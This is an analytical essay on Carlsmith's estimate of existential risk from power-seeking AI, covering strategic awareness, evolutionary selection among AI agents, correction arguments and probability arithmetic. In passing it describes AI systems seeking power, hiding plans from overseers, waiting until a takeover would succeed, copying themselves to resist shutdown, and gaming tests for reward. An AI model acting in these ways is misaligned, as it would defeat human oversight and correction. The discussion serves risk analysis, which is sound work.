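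In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the purchasing example. They gave 20 AI agents a difficult arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent earned 100 units per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a slightly rewritten copy of a successful agent's instructions. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for every token (roughly a fragment of a word) that an agent wrote. The researchers ran each market ten times.

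Average accuracy started at 37 percent in both markets. It rose to 94 percent in the one that fined mistakes and fell to 10 percent in the one that charged for words, where the instructions evolved towards phrases like "Silence is mandatory". The market that charged for words neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy, but models do arithmetic better when they write out their working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. This supports the worry that breeders who select on price will also get traits they didn't select for.

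The agents never learned the rules, their results or that they could go bankrupt. The underlying model could surely explain what bankruptcy is, so the experiment shows blind selection among systems that lacked the information to plan. That is a weaker result than showing it among systems incapable of planning. Accuracy also rose from 38 to 67 percent in a control group whose members the researchers replaced at random, though with only ten runs this may have been chance.

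Evidence from systems in use is weaker. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models that routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that passes only the tests it will face. This is what one would expect if training keeps whatever scores well, but it concerns how developers shape individual models, not how rival agents spread through an economy. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a simulation because, they say, most arguments about AI evolving in harmful ways are still abstract.

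If agents in use were drifting in a dangerous direction, ordinary testing might not reveal it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems (2026)*, a survey of agents that modify themselves, warns that every agent in a population may look adequately safe on its own while competition favours unsafe collective behaviour. Agents that skip safety checks perform a little better and spread, even if no individual agent becomes less careful.

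### What would make it irreversible

Changes in market share are reversible under the replicator equation. If buyers turned against the purchasing agents with unreadable records as soon as those agents had half the market, and the agents lost share at the rate they had gained it, they would be back to 1 percent in another 48 quarters. If the change can't be undone, the cause must be something else that happens while the agents are common.

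Selection could eliminate the alternatives altogether. The equation multiplies a type's existing share, so a type with no share stays at zero however good it would be. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for words, every surviving agent was descended from a single founder after only 25 rounds. Human skills can disappear in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs that they think AI will soon do, which makes the switch to AI more likely and harder to reverse. A city that wanted its human buyers back might find that nobody had learned the job for a generation.

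Going back must also be worse for each firm or country than carrying on. In one of Critch's versions, countries that strictly regulate the production web fall behind those that don't, and eventually loosen their rules. Governments that consider shutting the web down find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Carlsmith expects people to notice the problem in time when a system isn't seeking power, but here they would also have to act together, before going back became too harmful to bear. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues call for complete, centralised human control over how AI systems reproduce, to prevent things from getting that far.

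The change would also have to reach everywhere. If one large country still bought its food without the agents, it could lend its staff and methods to others. And the machines would have to keep running without human help. Kulveit and colleagues note that states and economies have often treated people terribly, but have always needed them, and have eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. The purchasing agents still rely on farmers, lorry drivers and electricians, without whom they would have nothing to buy and no power.

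Blind selection could probably end human control permanently only if machines did nearly all the essential work, including repairing and replacing themselves. It is hard to imagine such a world without some strategically aware systems, even if those systems played no part in the loss of control.

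## Is strategic awareness a necessary condition, a simplification or a choice of focus?

Carlsmith's reasons for leaving out systems like the purchasing agents are scattered across remarks and footnotes, which support several explanations. Each explanation implies a different use for his 5 percent estimate.

| If strategic awareness is… | then systems without it… | and the 5 percent is… |
|---|---|---|
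| a necessary condition | cannot cause a catastrophe through misalignment | roughly the whole risk from misaligned AI by 2070 |
| a simplification | add some risk that the premises miss | a lower bound that needs raising |
| a choice of focus | may be dangerous, but need an estimate of their own | the risk of one kind of catastrophe |
| redundant | will not exist once AI is capable enough | the same with or without the condition |

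### The case for a necessary condition

Carlsmith says he defined planning and strategic awareness to pick out the kind of thinking "required" for arguments about the usefulness of power to apply to a system's behavior. The main such argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same things useful, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. In his version, a misaligned system that plans with strategic awareness will, by default, seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

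Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to order medicines. Its designers want it to balance cost against supply, but its faulty objective is only to avoid empty shelves. Controlling the nearest port would help it do that. If its model of the world contains only stock levels and delivery times, it will keep placing orders as before. If its model also covers ports, customs officers and what the owner of a port can do, it might plan to take control of the port.

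Carlsmith argues that we should expect a system to seek power by default if it is planning in pursuit of a faulty objective, power would promote that objective, and its models let it recognise this. Without strategic awareness, the last condition fails and we lose our reason to expect power-seeking.

He says he tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions, which creates a risk of equivocation. Someone might use a loose sense of "strategic awareness" when judging whether people will build such systems and a strict sense when judging whether those systems would seek power. Both probabilities would then be high, and so would their product.

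This makes strategic awareness necessary for one argument. It would be necessary for a catastrophe only if systems without awareness don't seek power and systems that don't seek power can't cause a catastrophe.

Carlsmith's own evidence makes it doubtful that strategic awareness is a necessary condition for power-seeking. He illustrates instrumental convergence with the hide-and-seek agents, which knew nothing beyond their game and may not have been planning. He also allows that an AI system might come to value power for its own sake, perhaps because gaining power was correlated with doing well in training. Such a system would have to recognise power but would not need to understand what it is good for, just as a child can like sugar without knowing about calories. Carlsmith sets these cases aside. He also accepts that systems that are not APS might seek power, but does not say which of the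 three APS properties they would lack.

### Can people always stop a system that isn't seeking power?

The other claim depends on Carlsmith's argument about correction, that people should be able to stop a system in time if it isn't seeking power, because it is limited to the power it already has and won't resist. He contrasts power-seeking AI with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, whose damage can be terrible but is passive.

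Strategic awareness matters to this argument because it can help a system avoid correction. In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests that understanding the benefits of power may be closely related to understanding the consequences of getting caught. A system that understood both might behave perfectly until it expected a bid for power to succeed. Without that understanding, it might try to open a Bitcoin wallet in full view of the laboratory's staff, who would shut it down and learn from the attempt.

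Pathogens can do enormous harm without strategic awareness. In footnote 16, Carlsmith sets them apart from power-seeking AI because they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Elsewhere in the report, he cites an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, sixteen times the damage that premise 4 requires. The virus has no model of the world, and its initial reach did not limit the harm because it spread by copying itself.

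Pathogens can also get round people's defences without understanding them, as bacteria do when they become resistant to antibiotics. But they adapt only to measures people have already taken. A virus can't prepare for a vaccine that is still in the laboratory, or persuade officials to cancel it. Covid-19 came nowhere near ending human control of the future. The pandemic is good evidence that something can do far more harm than its initial power would suggest, but not that people would fail to stop such harm before it became existential.

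Computer viruses raise a similar problem. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that would be hard to correct because it has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. In the worst case, he says, people might have to shut down the internet to remove every copy. Most of that difficulty comes from the number of copies and not knowing where they are, so a program with no concept of power could cause it too. A strategically aware program would be worse, because it could go quiet when defenders were looking or make threats. Defenders who learn to find one unaware copy can find the rest if the copies are identical, but if the copies vary, defenders may remove only the ones they know how to detect while the others keep spreading.

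Neither case involves people wanting the thing that harms them. Dependence on a useful system is a more serious difficulty, because people can keep adding to the system's "existing power." Carlsmith's list of things a power-seeking AI system might do includes increasing human reliance on it, so he evidently regards reliance as a source of power. A system has just as much power over people who come to rely on it because it is cheap.

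Suppose the hospital lets its ordering staff go and closes its stockroom. The software won't stop the hospital from going back, but patients may go without medicines while the hospital finds and trains new staff. The best reply is that software that doesn't resist the change won't sabotage it either, so the hospital can leave it running while the new staff learn the job. Dependence on a passive system therefore delays correction but need not prevent it, provided somebody still knows how to do the work and is willing to pay for the change.

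That willingness is the weakest point in the correction argument. Carlsmith uses a comparison with climate change to show that warnings may not be enough to stop people from using dangerous AI. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior officials began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, he wrote, the problem was still getting worse, partly because so many actors were involved and those who could do harm did not bear all of it themselves.

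But carbon dioxide doesn't seek power, so climate change shows at most that people may fail to correct known problems that don't resist correction. Carlsmith notes that harm from AI might be more immediate and direct, and easier to trace to its cause. That would help with a system that steals money, but much less with dependence that builds up across thousands of firms, with no culprit and no single day when things went wrong. His examples of successful restraint suggest the same thing. High-profile accidents contributed to cutbacks in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, but slow dependence may never cause such an accident.

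So the correction argument gives a good reason to think that systems that don't seek power are less dangerous than systems that do. It doesn't show that the risk from systems that don't seek power is negligible, although none of these comparisons involves an existential catastrophe either. The argument doesn't justify treating the 5 percent as the whole risk from misaligned AI.

### What would replace awareness?

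Carlsmith calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds, which suggests that he saw the premises as a convenient approximation. If strategic awareness is only a simplification, one should be able to do without it. He agrees that one could drop terms like "agency" and "objectives" and talk directly about AI systems that cause unintended existential catastrophes, but says one would then need some other reason to expect such catastrophes.

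Footnote 87 contains a sketch of such a reason, based on how behaviour learned in training generalises, or carries over, to new situations. Applied to the hospital's ordering system, it goes like this:

1. The system has kept the shelves full through strikes, floods and factory closures.
2. A national shortage is a situation to which we should expect this success to carry over.
3. In a national shortage, controlling the port would keep the shelves full.
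4. So we should expect the system to take control of the port.

None of these steps refers to what the system understands. Carlsmith thinks the argument depends heavily on the second step, which might fail. If the system succeeded in the past by ordering early, it might order early again and run out. If we knew that it planned with a broad and accurate model of the world, we would have much better reason to expect it to find a new solution to a new problem.

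Carlsmith also points out that developers train systems partly by penalising any power-seeking they can see. The ordering system may have always kept the shelves full without seizing anything, and may continue to. This weakens the prediction, though he thinks a similar doubt applies to aware systems, because nobody knows how far training against visible power-seeking also removes the power-seeking developers can't see.

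The two versions overlap more than they seem to, because Carlsmith counts a system as aware if treating it as aware gives the right predictions. Suppose the ordering system took over the port or lobbied the customs office whenever that helped, and hid its plans from the ministry that could overrule both. It would count as strategically aware, whatever was going on inside it. Footnote 87 mainly adds systems that gain power in a few kinds of situation but blunder in others.

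Carlsmith also treats his premises as more than an approximation. He writes that he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of them were false. He would also take substantial comfort from learning that APS systems were not uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want AI to do. So although his estimate is a lower bound, he evidently thought the risk it leaves out was small. This judgement was about power-seeking AI and does not cover systems that gain power without seeking it.

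### Why focus on aware systems?

Carlsmith describes his subject as "a very specific type of worry" and says there are lots of other ways to worry about AI, including about existential catastrophe. This is the most direct evidence that the restriction to strategically aware systems is a choice of focus, but it doesn't explain why he chose it. People often defend a focus by calling it the tractable part of a problem, which could mean the easiest part to argue for, the easiest to act on, or the most dangerous.

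There is strong evidence that awareness makes the danger easier to argue for. Carlsmith finds the argument without it, attempted in footnote 87, less convincing. A reader who doubts that an aware planner would seek power can at least examine explicit reasoning about what the planner wants and knows.

There is much less evidence that he thought aware systems were the easiest to do something about. He says early in the report that he won't discuss which interventions are available or how they compare with other work. He mentions preventing planning and awareness as one way to control a system's capabilities, but expects that to be difficult.

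Carlsmith does say that his subject, power-seeking, is the most dangerous one, or nearly so. He calls it the "most salient route" to catastrophe and writes that it creates more existential risk than other misaligned behaviour. He also disagrees with Critch, who thinks researchers should concentrate on situations involving many people and many AI systems. Carlsmith says he would feel substantially better if developers could reliably make AI systems do what the developers intended.

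But these remarks rank power-seeking above other misaligned behaviour, not power-seekers that understand power above those that don't. Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking mainly because it is dangerous, and on awareness mainly because it makes power-seeking predictable.

The best-supported explanation is that strategic awareness is a choice of focus. The 5 percent estimate covers only catastrophes caused by strategically aware, misaligned AI systems that seek power. It may be sensible for that kind of risk, but it isn't an estimate of the total risk from AI and can't be compared directly with one.

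### Would capable systems be aware anyway?

Strategic awareness would be a redundant condition if every system capable enough to matter also understood power. Carlsmith comes close to this view in his later essays. He thinks that planners smarter than people will, by default, be able to understand how to gain power and what its benefits are.

His preferred threshold for advanced capability was machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but his 2021 definition deliberately sets a much lower one, under which a system need only excel at some tasks that confer power. With the higher threshold, the awareness condition would have excluded almost nothing, because such machines could also run a government department or plan a military campaign, which require strategic awareness. Under the 2021 definition, the condition excludes some systems, such as a chip-design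 system that knows nothing about people.

Carlsmith still thought in February 2025 that AI systems could be capable without being strategically aware, writing in the essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* that people could probably get a large amount of useful intellectual work out of AI systems that lack the relevant awareness.

Even if he is wrong and every capable system turns out to be strategically aware, the estimate would still be incomplete. The awareness part of premise 1 would be true, but people could still lose control in a way that didn't depend on any person's or AI's understanding of power. For example, a firm might sell purchasing software that could explain exactly what a monopoly is but became indispensable only because of its file format.

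### From understanding power to considering it

Carlsmith's 2024 and 2025 lists of prerequisites for power-seeking do not include strategic awareness as a separate item. In the 2024 essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he instead requires that the system's search for plans include a plan for taking over. In the 2025 essay, he uses nearly the same list but applies it more broadly than to taking over the world, to "going rogue", his term for seeking power in problematic and unintended ways.

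| What the system needs | What this means | Something or someone that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | It can look for plans, choose between them and carry them out | A thermostat |
| Behaviour driven by planning | Its planning actually produces what it does | A language model that writes a good business plan but does not choose its words for their effects |
| Coherent execution | It follows a plan through | A person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't |
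| Consideration of rogue options | Its search includes plans to go rogue | A person with no conscience who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour |
| Concern for outcomes | It cares at least a little about bringing something about | A system that cares only about obeying a rule, whatever happens as a result |
| A long enough time horizon | It cares about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful | A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code |
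| Favourable incentives | Going rogue looks better to it, overall, than its best alternative | An employee who could steal from her company but would rather keep her job |

Under the later requirements, a system must consider taking a route to power as well as know about it. The strategically aware version of the electrical grid system never considers taking one, so it meets only the 2021 definition. Anyone who added the new condition to premise 1 would therefore have to lower the probability of that premise and raise the probability of premise 3 or 4, to avoid counting the same doubt twice.

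Carlsmith finds a system's failure to consider such plans more reassuring in some cases than in others. Some people never think of embezzling from their employer and would reject the idea at once if they did. A person with no conscience would happily rob a neighbour and has only overlooked the opportunity. If AI systems were like the second kind of person, Carlsmith says, our safety would depend on a superintelligent system continuing to make mistakes by its own standards.

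The last row of the table addresses a common criticism of instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. To argue for existential catastrophe, one must also show that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Strategic awareness lets a system see that power would help, but the system may still decide that pursuing it would sacrifice too much else that it values.

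Carlsmith largely accepts this. In a footnote to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he calls his 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the trade-offs that an AI system would face, and lists Thorstad among those who had raised such objections. In the 2025 essay, he compares an AI system with an employee who thinks she has an even chance of getting away with stealing $10 million. She has to weigh the money and a life on the run against her dislike of lying and stealing, the consequences of getting caught, and how much she likes her present life.

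Both essays are explicitly about typical cases, and their wording suggests a choice of focus rather than a claim about what every AI catastrophe must involve. In 2024, Carlsmith assumes that an AI system counts as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts the plan will help it do so, and he says that others may relax this assumption. He adds in a footnote that a takeover might begin with systems that only want somewhat more freedom or resources, although he expects they would at some point aim at takeover directly. In 2025, he says he is concentrating on the "most paradigmatic" type of rogue behaviour.

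Carlsmith also says that each prerequisite gives people a possible way to intervene. They could limit what a system knows, shorten its time horizon, make its legitimate options more attractive, or train it to be averse to the things it would have to do to gain power. The last of these depends on the system being able to recognise what it is doing. Giving every purchasing agent a strong aversion to taking power from people would make no difference, because none of them ever considers a plan that it would recognise as taking power.

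## How does the premise change the arithmetic?

Carlsmith's six credences multiply to 5.1 percent, which is the probability he gives to all six premises being true together. If they are all true, an existential catastrophe has happened, because premise 6 says so. But a catastrophe could also happen with one of them false. The purchasing agents could end human control in a world where nobody can build APS systems, for example. The full probability therefore has two parts:

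P(AI catastrophe) = P(all six premises true) + P(AI catastrophe, and at least one premise false)

The second part, the omitted risk, can't be negative, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of AI catastrophe and equals it only if the omitted risk is zero. The product can understate the probability because, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), the six claims add a fair number of assumptions that some risk scenarios violate.

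"Lower bound" here means a bound on one person's total, given that person's credences, so it doesn't mean that the real risk is at least 5 percent. Shah put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got a lower bound of 3 percent, then raised it to about 4 percent because he thought he had underestimated premise 4. Someone with very low credences could have a lower bound close to zero.

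Engineers use the same structure in fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) describes two basic gates, an AND gate, where several things must all go wrong, and an OR gate, where any one of them is enough. Carlsmith's premises form an AND gate, which is why he multiplies their probabilities. An estimate of the total risk of AI catastrophe would need an OR gate above this AND gate, with his argument as one input.

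Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object for this reason to using one multiplication for every kind of AI risk. They argue that how much a factor such as autonomy matters depends on the pathway, and that people can do severe harm with systems that have little of it. They add that blocking one step reduces the risk of the pathway it belongs to, but that anyone making a claim about overall risk must also consider the other pathways.

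### Dropping the awareness requirement

For someone who estimates consistently, removing a condition usually changes the answer much less than one would expect. Dropping a factor below 100 percent would make the product bigger if the other factors stayed the same, but the later credences change too.

Suppose Carlsmith had defined his systems by capability and planning alone, and had judged it 75 percent likely that people will be able to build them by 2070. (The 75 is invented, since he gives no such figure.) Premise 1 would then rise from 65 to 75 percent. In 65 of every 75 worlds where people can build these systems, they can build strategically aware ones, and the remaining five premises have a combined probability of 7.9 percent, as before. In the other 10, they can build only planners that lack strategic awareness. Let r be the probability of catastrophe in those worlds.

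The law of total probability states that the overall probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in the different cases, weighted by how likely each case is. So the combined credence for everything after premise 1 becomes

(65/75 × 7.9%) + (10/75 × r)

and multiplying that by the new premise 1 gives

75% × [(65/75 × 7.9%) + (10/75 × r)] = 5.1% + (10% × r)

If unaware planners are harmless, the combined credence in the later premises falls from 7.9 percent to 6.9 percent, which cancels the rise in premise 1 to 75 percent. If unaware planners carry a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the total rises by 0.2 percentage points. Raising premise 1 without changing the later credences would give a total of 5.9 percent, which is right only if unaware planners are as dangerous as aware ones.

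The awareness requirement lowers the estimate by exactly the amount of risk it excludes, and the size of that risk is an empirical question. Making the argument longer does not in itself lower the estimate.

### Splitting the omitted risk by world

The example above still requires planning, and it ignores whatever unaware systems do in worlds where people can also build aware ones. The purchasing agents need a wider split. Carlsmith's first two credences divide the future into three kinds of world:

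- In 35 percent of cases, nobody can build APS systems at a feasible cost by 2070.
- In 13 percent (20 percent of the remaining 65), people can build them but have no strong incentive to.
- In 52 percent, people can build them and have strong incentives to.

Carlsmith bases his 65 percent mainly on a forecast of general AI progress, so the remaining 35 percent presumably consists mostly of worlds where AI is less capable. Blind selection could still cause a catastrophe in those worlds, but people are less likely to lose control permanently if machines can't do most of the essential work.

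The purchasing agents fit most naturally in the worlds that make up the 13 percent. Carlsmith writes that in these worlds systems without the APS properties are "basically the only game in town" for automating advanced work. People might use such systems to run most of the economy.

All of Carlsmith's 5.1 percent risk falls within the 52 percent probability that premises 1 and 2 are both true, so if they are true, the chance of catastrophe by his route is about 9.9 percent (5.1 divided by 52). But unaware systems don't disappear when aware ones arrive. Carlsmith expects APS systems to appear among a wide variety of other systems, which may have large effects of their own and may also help people manage the danger from APS systems. If blind selection among those other systems ended human control while the aware ones behaved well, premises 1 and 2 would both be true, but the 5.1 percent would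 not include that catastrophe.

The table shows two cases. Each rate is the probability, within that kind of world, that unaware systems cause a catastrophe that Carlsmith's six premises do not already cover. The rates are illustrations. They do not come from any study, and Carlsmith does not give any.

| World by 2070 | Share | Low rate | Points added | High rate | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
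| APS systems not feasible | 35% | 1% | 0.35 | 5% | 1.75 |
| Feasible, no strong incentives | 13% | 5% | 0.65 | 20% | 2.6 |
| Feasible, strong incentives | 52% | 1% | 0.52 | 10% | 5.2 |
| Omitted risk from unaware systems | | | about 1.5 | | about 9.6 |
| Total with the original 5.1 | | | about 6.7 | | about 14.7 |

The original estimate is slightly too low in the low case. In the high case, the risk the premises leave out is nearly twice the risk they cover.

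The high case is less extreme than it may look. Its 10 percent for the last kind of world is close to the 9.9 percent that Carlsmith's credences imply for aware systems there, so someone who thinks the two dangers are about equal once AI is that advanced could accept it. Carlsmith's correction argument implies a much lower rate, but someone who finds that argument weak for systems that people depend on could reach similar numbers.

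Each extra percentage point on the catastrophe rate for the 52 percent adds 0.52 points to the total, while an extra point on the rate for worlds without strong incentives adds 0.13. Even certain catastrophe in those worlds would add only 13 points. Someone who looks for omitted risk by asking what happens if premise 2 is false will therefore find the most vivid scenario but may miss the largest term.

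*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* provides a very rough check. In it, 75 researchers supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median respondent put a total of 50 percent on the three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control. If Carlsmith's 5.1 percent were likewise half of the total risk, the omitted risk would be about 5 percentage points, between the two cases in the table.

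The match is loose, though. The other half includes every other kind of AI catastrophe, so only part of it could be blind selection. The first half isn't purely Carlsmith's kind of risk either, because one of its three takeover scenarios is Christiano's measurement story, which doesn't depend on any system being aware of power. The respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

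### Carlsmith's allowance of a point or two

Carlsmith raises his 5.1 percent by "maybe a percentage point or two" and calls the adjustment, which covers only power-seeking, especially unprincipled. The low case adds 1.5 points. Unless the purchasing agents count as power-seekers, those points have to be added on top of his adjustment, which brings the total to between 7.7 and 8.7 percent. If the agents do count, the two additions overlap, and including both in full would count some catastrophes twice.

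He explains how he thought about the gap in replies to readers of his forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He says the first premise is fairly weak and premises 4 to 6 follow from almost any catastrophe of the kind he has in mind, so premises 2 and 3 are the most likely to be false when such a catastrophe happens. He did not think the scenarios he could see in which either was false made up more than about half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

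A limit of half the total would allow the omitted power-seeking risk to be as large as the 5.1 percent estimate, for a total of about 10 percent. An allowance of one or two percentage points makes the omitted risk between 16 and 28 percent of the total. The two statements are compatible, since the allowance is a best guess and half is a ceiling, but a reader who treats one or two points as a firm limit is relying on that figure more than he did.

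His reasoning also works only for the catastrophes he was discussing. Blind selection can end human control without any APS system seeking power, so premise 4 doesn't follow from it. Another reader of the same post warned that a narrow definition can shift risk from "misaligned AI" to "AI in general", which lowers the first estimate and may leave people feeling safer than they should. The reader suggested that anyone who estimates a specific risk also give an overall figure for AI.

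### Two routes in one world

The rates in the table exclude catastrophes that the six premises already cover. Without that restriction, adding them to 5.1 percent would count some worlds twice. The rule for an OR gate is

P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y)

Suppose someone estimates that unaware systems, considered by themselves, would end human control in 10 percent of the worlds where people can build APS systems and want to. Carlsmith's route leads to catastrophe in 9.9 percent of the same worlds. If the two were independent, both would occur in about 1 percent of those worlds, so the combined rate would be 18.9 percent instead of their sum, 19.9. Unaware systems would then add 4.7 points to the overall estimate instead of 5.2.

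The two routes may well not be independent. Governments that can't agree on how to restrain aware systems would probably also struggle to get rid of indispensable purchasing software, so the same worlds would tend to suffer both failures. At the extreme, the second route would add almost nothing to the total risk, because the first would also ruin nearly every world that the second did. But a damaging failure by aware systems could also make the second route less likely. Carlsmith can imagine a sufficiently frightening failure leading to large-scale bans on certain automated systems, and such bans might cover the purchasing agents too. The overlap would then be smaller than independence implies.

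*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) avoids the problem by building the correction into its formula. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over with probability p₂, after which either of two paths can lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The factor (1 − p₃) restricts the second term to worlds that avoid the first path, so no world is counted twice. But p₄ must then be a judgement about those worlds in particular, which are likely to be safer than average in other ways.

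Some catastrophes would have both causes. If purchasing agents made every city dependent on them and a strategically aware system then exploited that dependence to take control, the case would count toward the 5.1 percent, because the system's power-seeking would have disempowered humanity. If people had already lost control permanently before the aware system acted, the case would count toward the omitted risk. Borderline cases need a rule, but the total is the same under any rule that counts each case exactly once.

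### A check from the appendix

Carlsmith worried that the number of premises might affect his answer, so in an appendix he restates the argument with three. He keeps premise 1 (65 percent) and premise 3, on the difficulty of building safe APS systems (now 35 percent). He replaces the rest with a single new premise, that the deployed systems will disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20 percent).

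This version asks for less. It doesn't mention strong incentives, and it has no separate step for a trillion dollars of damage. Any world that satisfies all six premises satisfies these three, so the shorter argument should give at least as high a probability. It gives a lower one:

65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%

Carlsmith's 35 percent is consistent with the 40 percent in the long version. He explains in a footnote that the figure is lower because it no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them it is harder for a system to look attractive to deploy. By the law of total probability, his numbers imply a 15 percent credence for this premise when incentives are weak, since 80 percent of 40 plus 20 percent of 15 is 35.

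The last figure is too low. It would have to be at least 22.6 percent for the total to reach the 5.1 percent of the longer version, and it should probably be somewhat higher because the shorter version also covers catastrophes in worlds without strong incentives. If misaligned systems were as dangerous in those worlds as elsewhere, the figure would be 24.7 percent and the total 5.6 percent.

Carlsmith says he tried to keep his numbers consistent, and he probably just chose a round one. He reports both results as about 5 percent, which hides the discrepancy. Choosing 25 percent instead of 20 would have raised the product by 1.1 points to 5.7, which he would have had to report as 6. Picking a different multiple of five for one premise can therefore change the result by an amount equal to most of the low case. The mismatch was bigger in a later exercise with forecasters who had strong track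 records. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports their overall probability as 1 percent, though their median credences multiply to about 0.2 percent.

The appendix can't show how much the awareness requirement matters, because the three premises are still about APS systems. Carlsmith also reverses the argument to estimate the probability that things go well, at about 95 percent, but this covers only the particular catastrophe he describes. If his 5 percent is a lower bound on the probability of AI catastrophe, the 95 percent is an upper bound on the probability of avoiding one.

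### How much the estimate moves anyway

Carlsmith's range for the product is about 1 to 40 percent, and in the draft he first shared, the low end was 0.1 percent. A product of six numbers can vary this much without any extreme inputs. Six credences of 46 percent multiply to about 1 percent, and six of 86 percent multiply to about 40 percent. He also drew values at random from a range for each premise, which gave a narrower spread, but he notes that this method misses some of the correlations between the premises.

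The 1.5 points of the low case are hardly noticeable against a range like that. The 9.6 points of the high case would matter to almost anyone, since they would raise a central estimate of 5 percent to nearly 15. The range doesn't already include either addition, because its upper end comes from Carlsmith's pessimism about aware, power-seeking systems, and a person could be optimistic about those and still worry about blind selection. The omission always lowers the estimate, so averaging many people's products would reduce the scatter but leave the total too low.

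A reader in 2026 might want to raise the first two credences. Doing so changes the product much more than it changes the omitted risk. If both were 90 percent and everything else stayed the same, the three kinds of world would have shares of 10, 9 and 81 percent, and the product would rise from 5.1 to 8.0 percent. With the same illustrative rates, the omitted risk would fall from 1.5 to 1.4 points in the low case and rise from 9.6 to 10.4 points in the high case.

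## Do people give different numbers when the premises are spelled out?

People don't reliably give the same probability of AI catastrophe when an argument is divided into more or fewer steps, and they don't reliably allow the right amount for anything the steps leave out. The awareness requirement could therefore change someone's estimate by more or less than the risk it excludes.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

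Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks multiplying the probabilities of many steps together is a bad way to forecast anything. In a 2016 Facebook post, he named the mistake the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His main example is the election forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and got 2 percent. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74 percent.

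Yudkowsky blames three habits: people judge the later stages without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened, they overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so each extra stage lowers the product. A wiki article on the *multiple stage fallacy* criticizes Silver a little less. It accepts that a low number may have been reasonable in 2015, and identifies the mistake as assuming that a candidate who had already survived four stages would still face even odds at each of the last two.

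Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, criticizes Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step something like 50 percent, so an argument with n steps tends towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

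Carlsmith's credences don't fit this pattern very well. They run from 40 to 95 percent, and when he cut the argument to three premises, his answer fell slightly instead of rising towards 12.5 percent. But he was trying to make the two versions agree, so we can learn little from this about how someone new to the argument would answer.

Soares also tried the method on himself. With three steps he gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He correctly guessed that six steps would give him a lower answer. He gave 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to about 69 percent. His estimate fell by eight points even though he was watching for the effect, so other people's may fall more. His numbers aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's because he was estimating the danger from his own, broader category of AI systems.

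Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called his estimate of whether cryonics would work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later.) Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he had thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulation of him would cost too much, because a world that got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none that added much to the probability.

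Kaufman conceded that it is hard to react to an imagined surprise as strongly as to a real one, so he thinks people should take such estimates less seriously. He also conceded that his first attempt listed so many kinds of "other" failure that together they came to 75 percent, which he later reduced. But he thinks breaking a large question into steps usually helps. Businesses do this to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and he says their estimates are much better than guesses at the overall rate. He asked for more examples, successful or not, since two are hardly enough to show that a method fails.

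His comparison is a fair defence of multiplication, but businesses can count how many people drop out at each step and adjust, which nobody can do with human extinction.

### Short arguments can mislead too

Carlsmith accepts that his method carries these risks, but replies that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things must happen for its conclusion to be true. In his exchange with Soares, he gives the example of a prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. It would be a mistake to judge that as a single claim. He thinks the skill lies in splitting an argument into as many parts as it really has.

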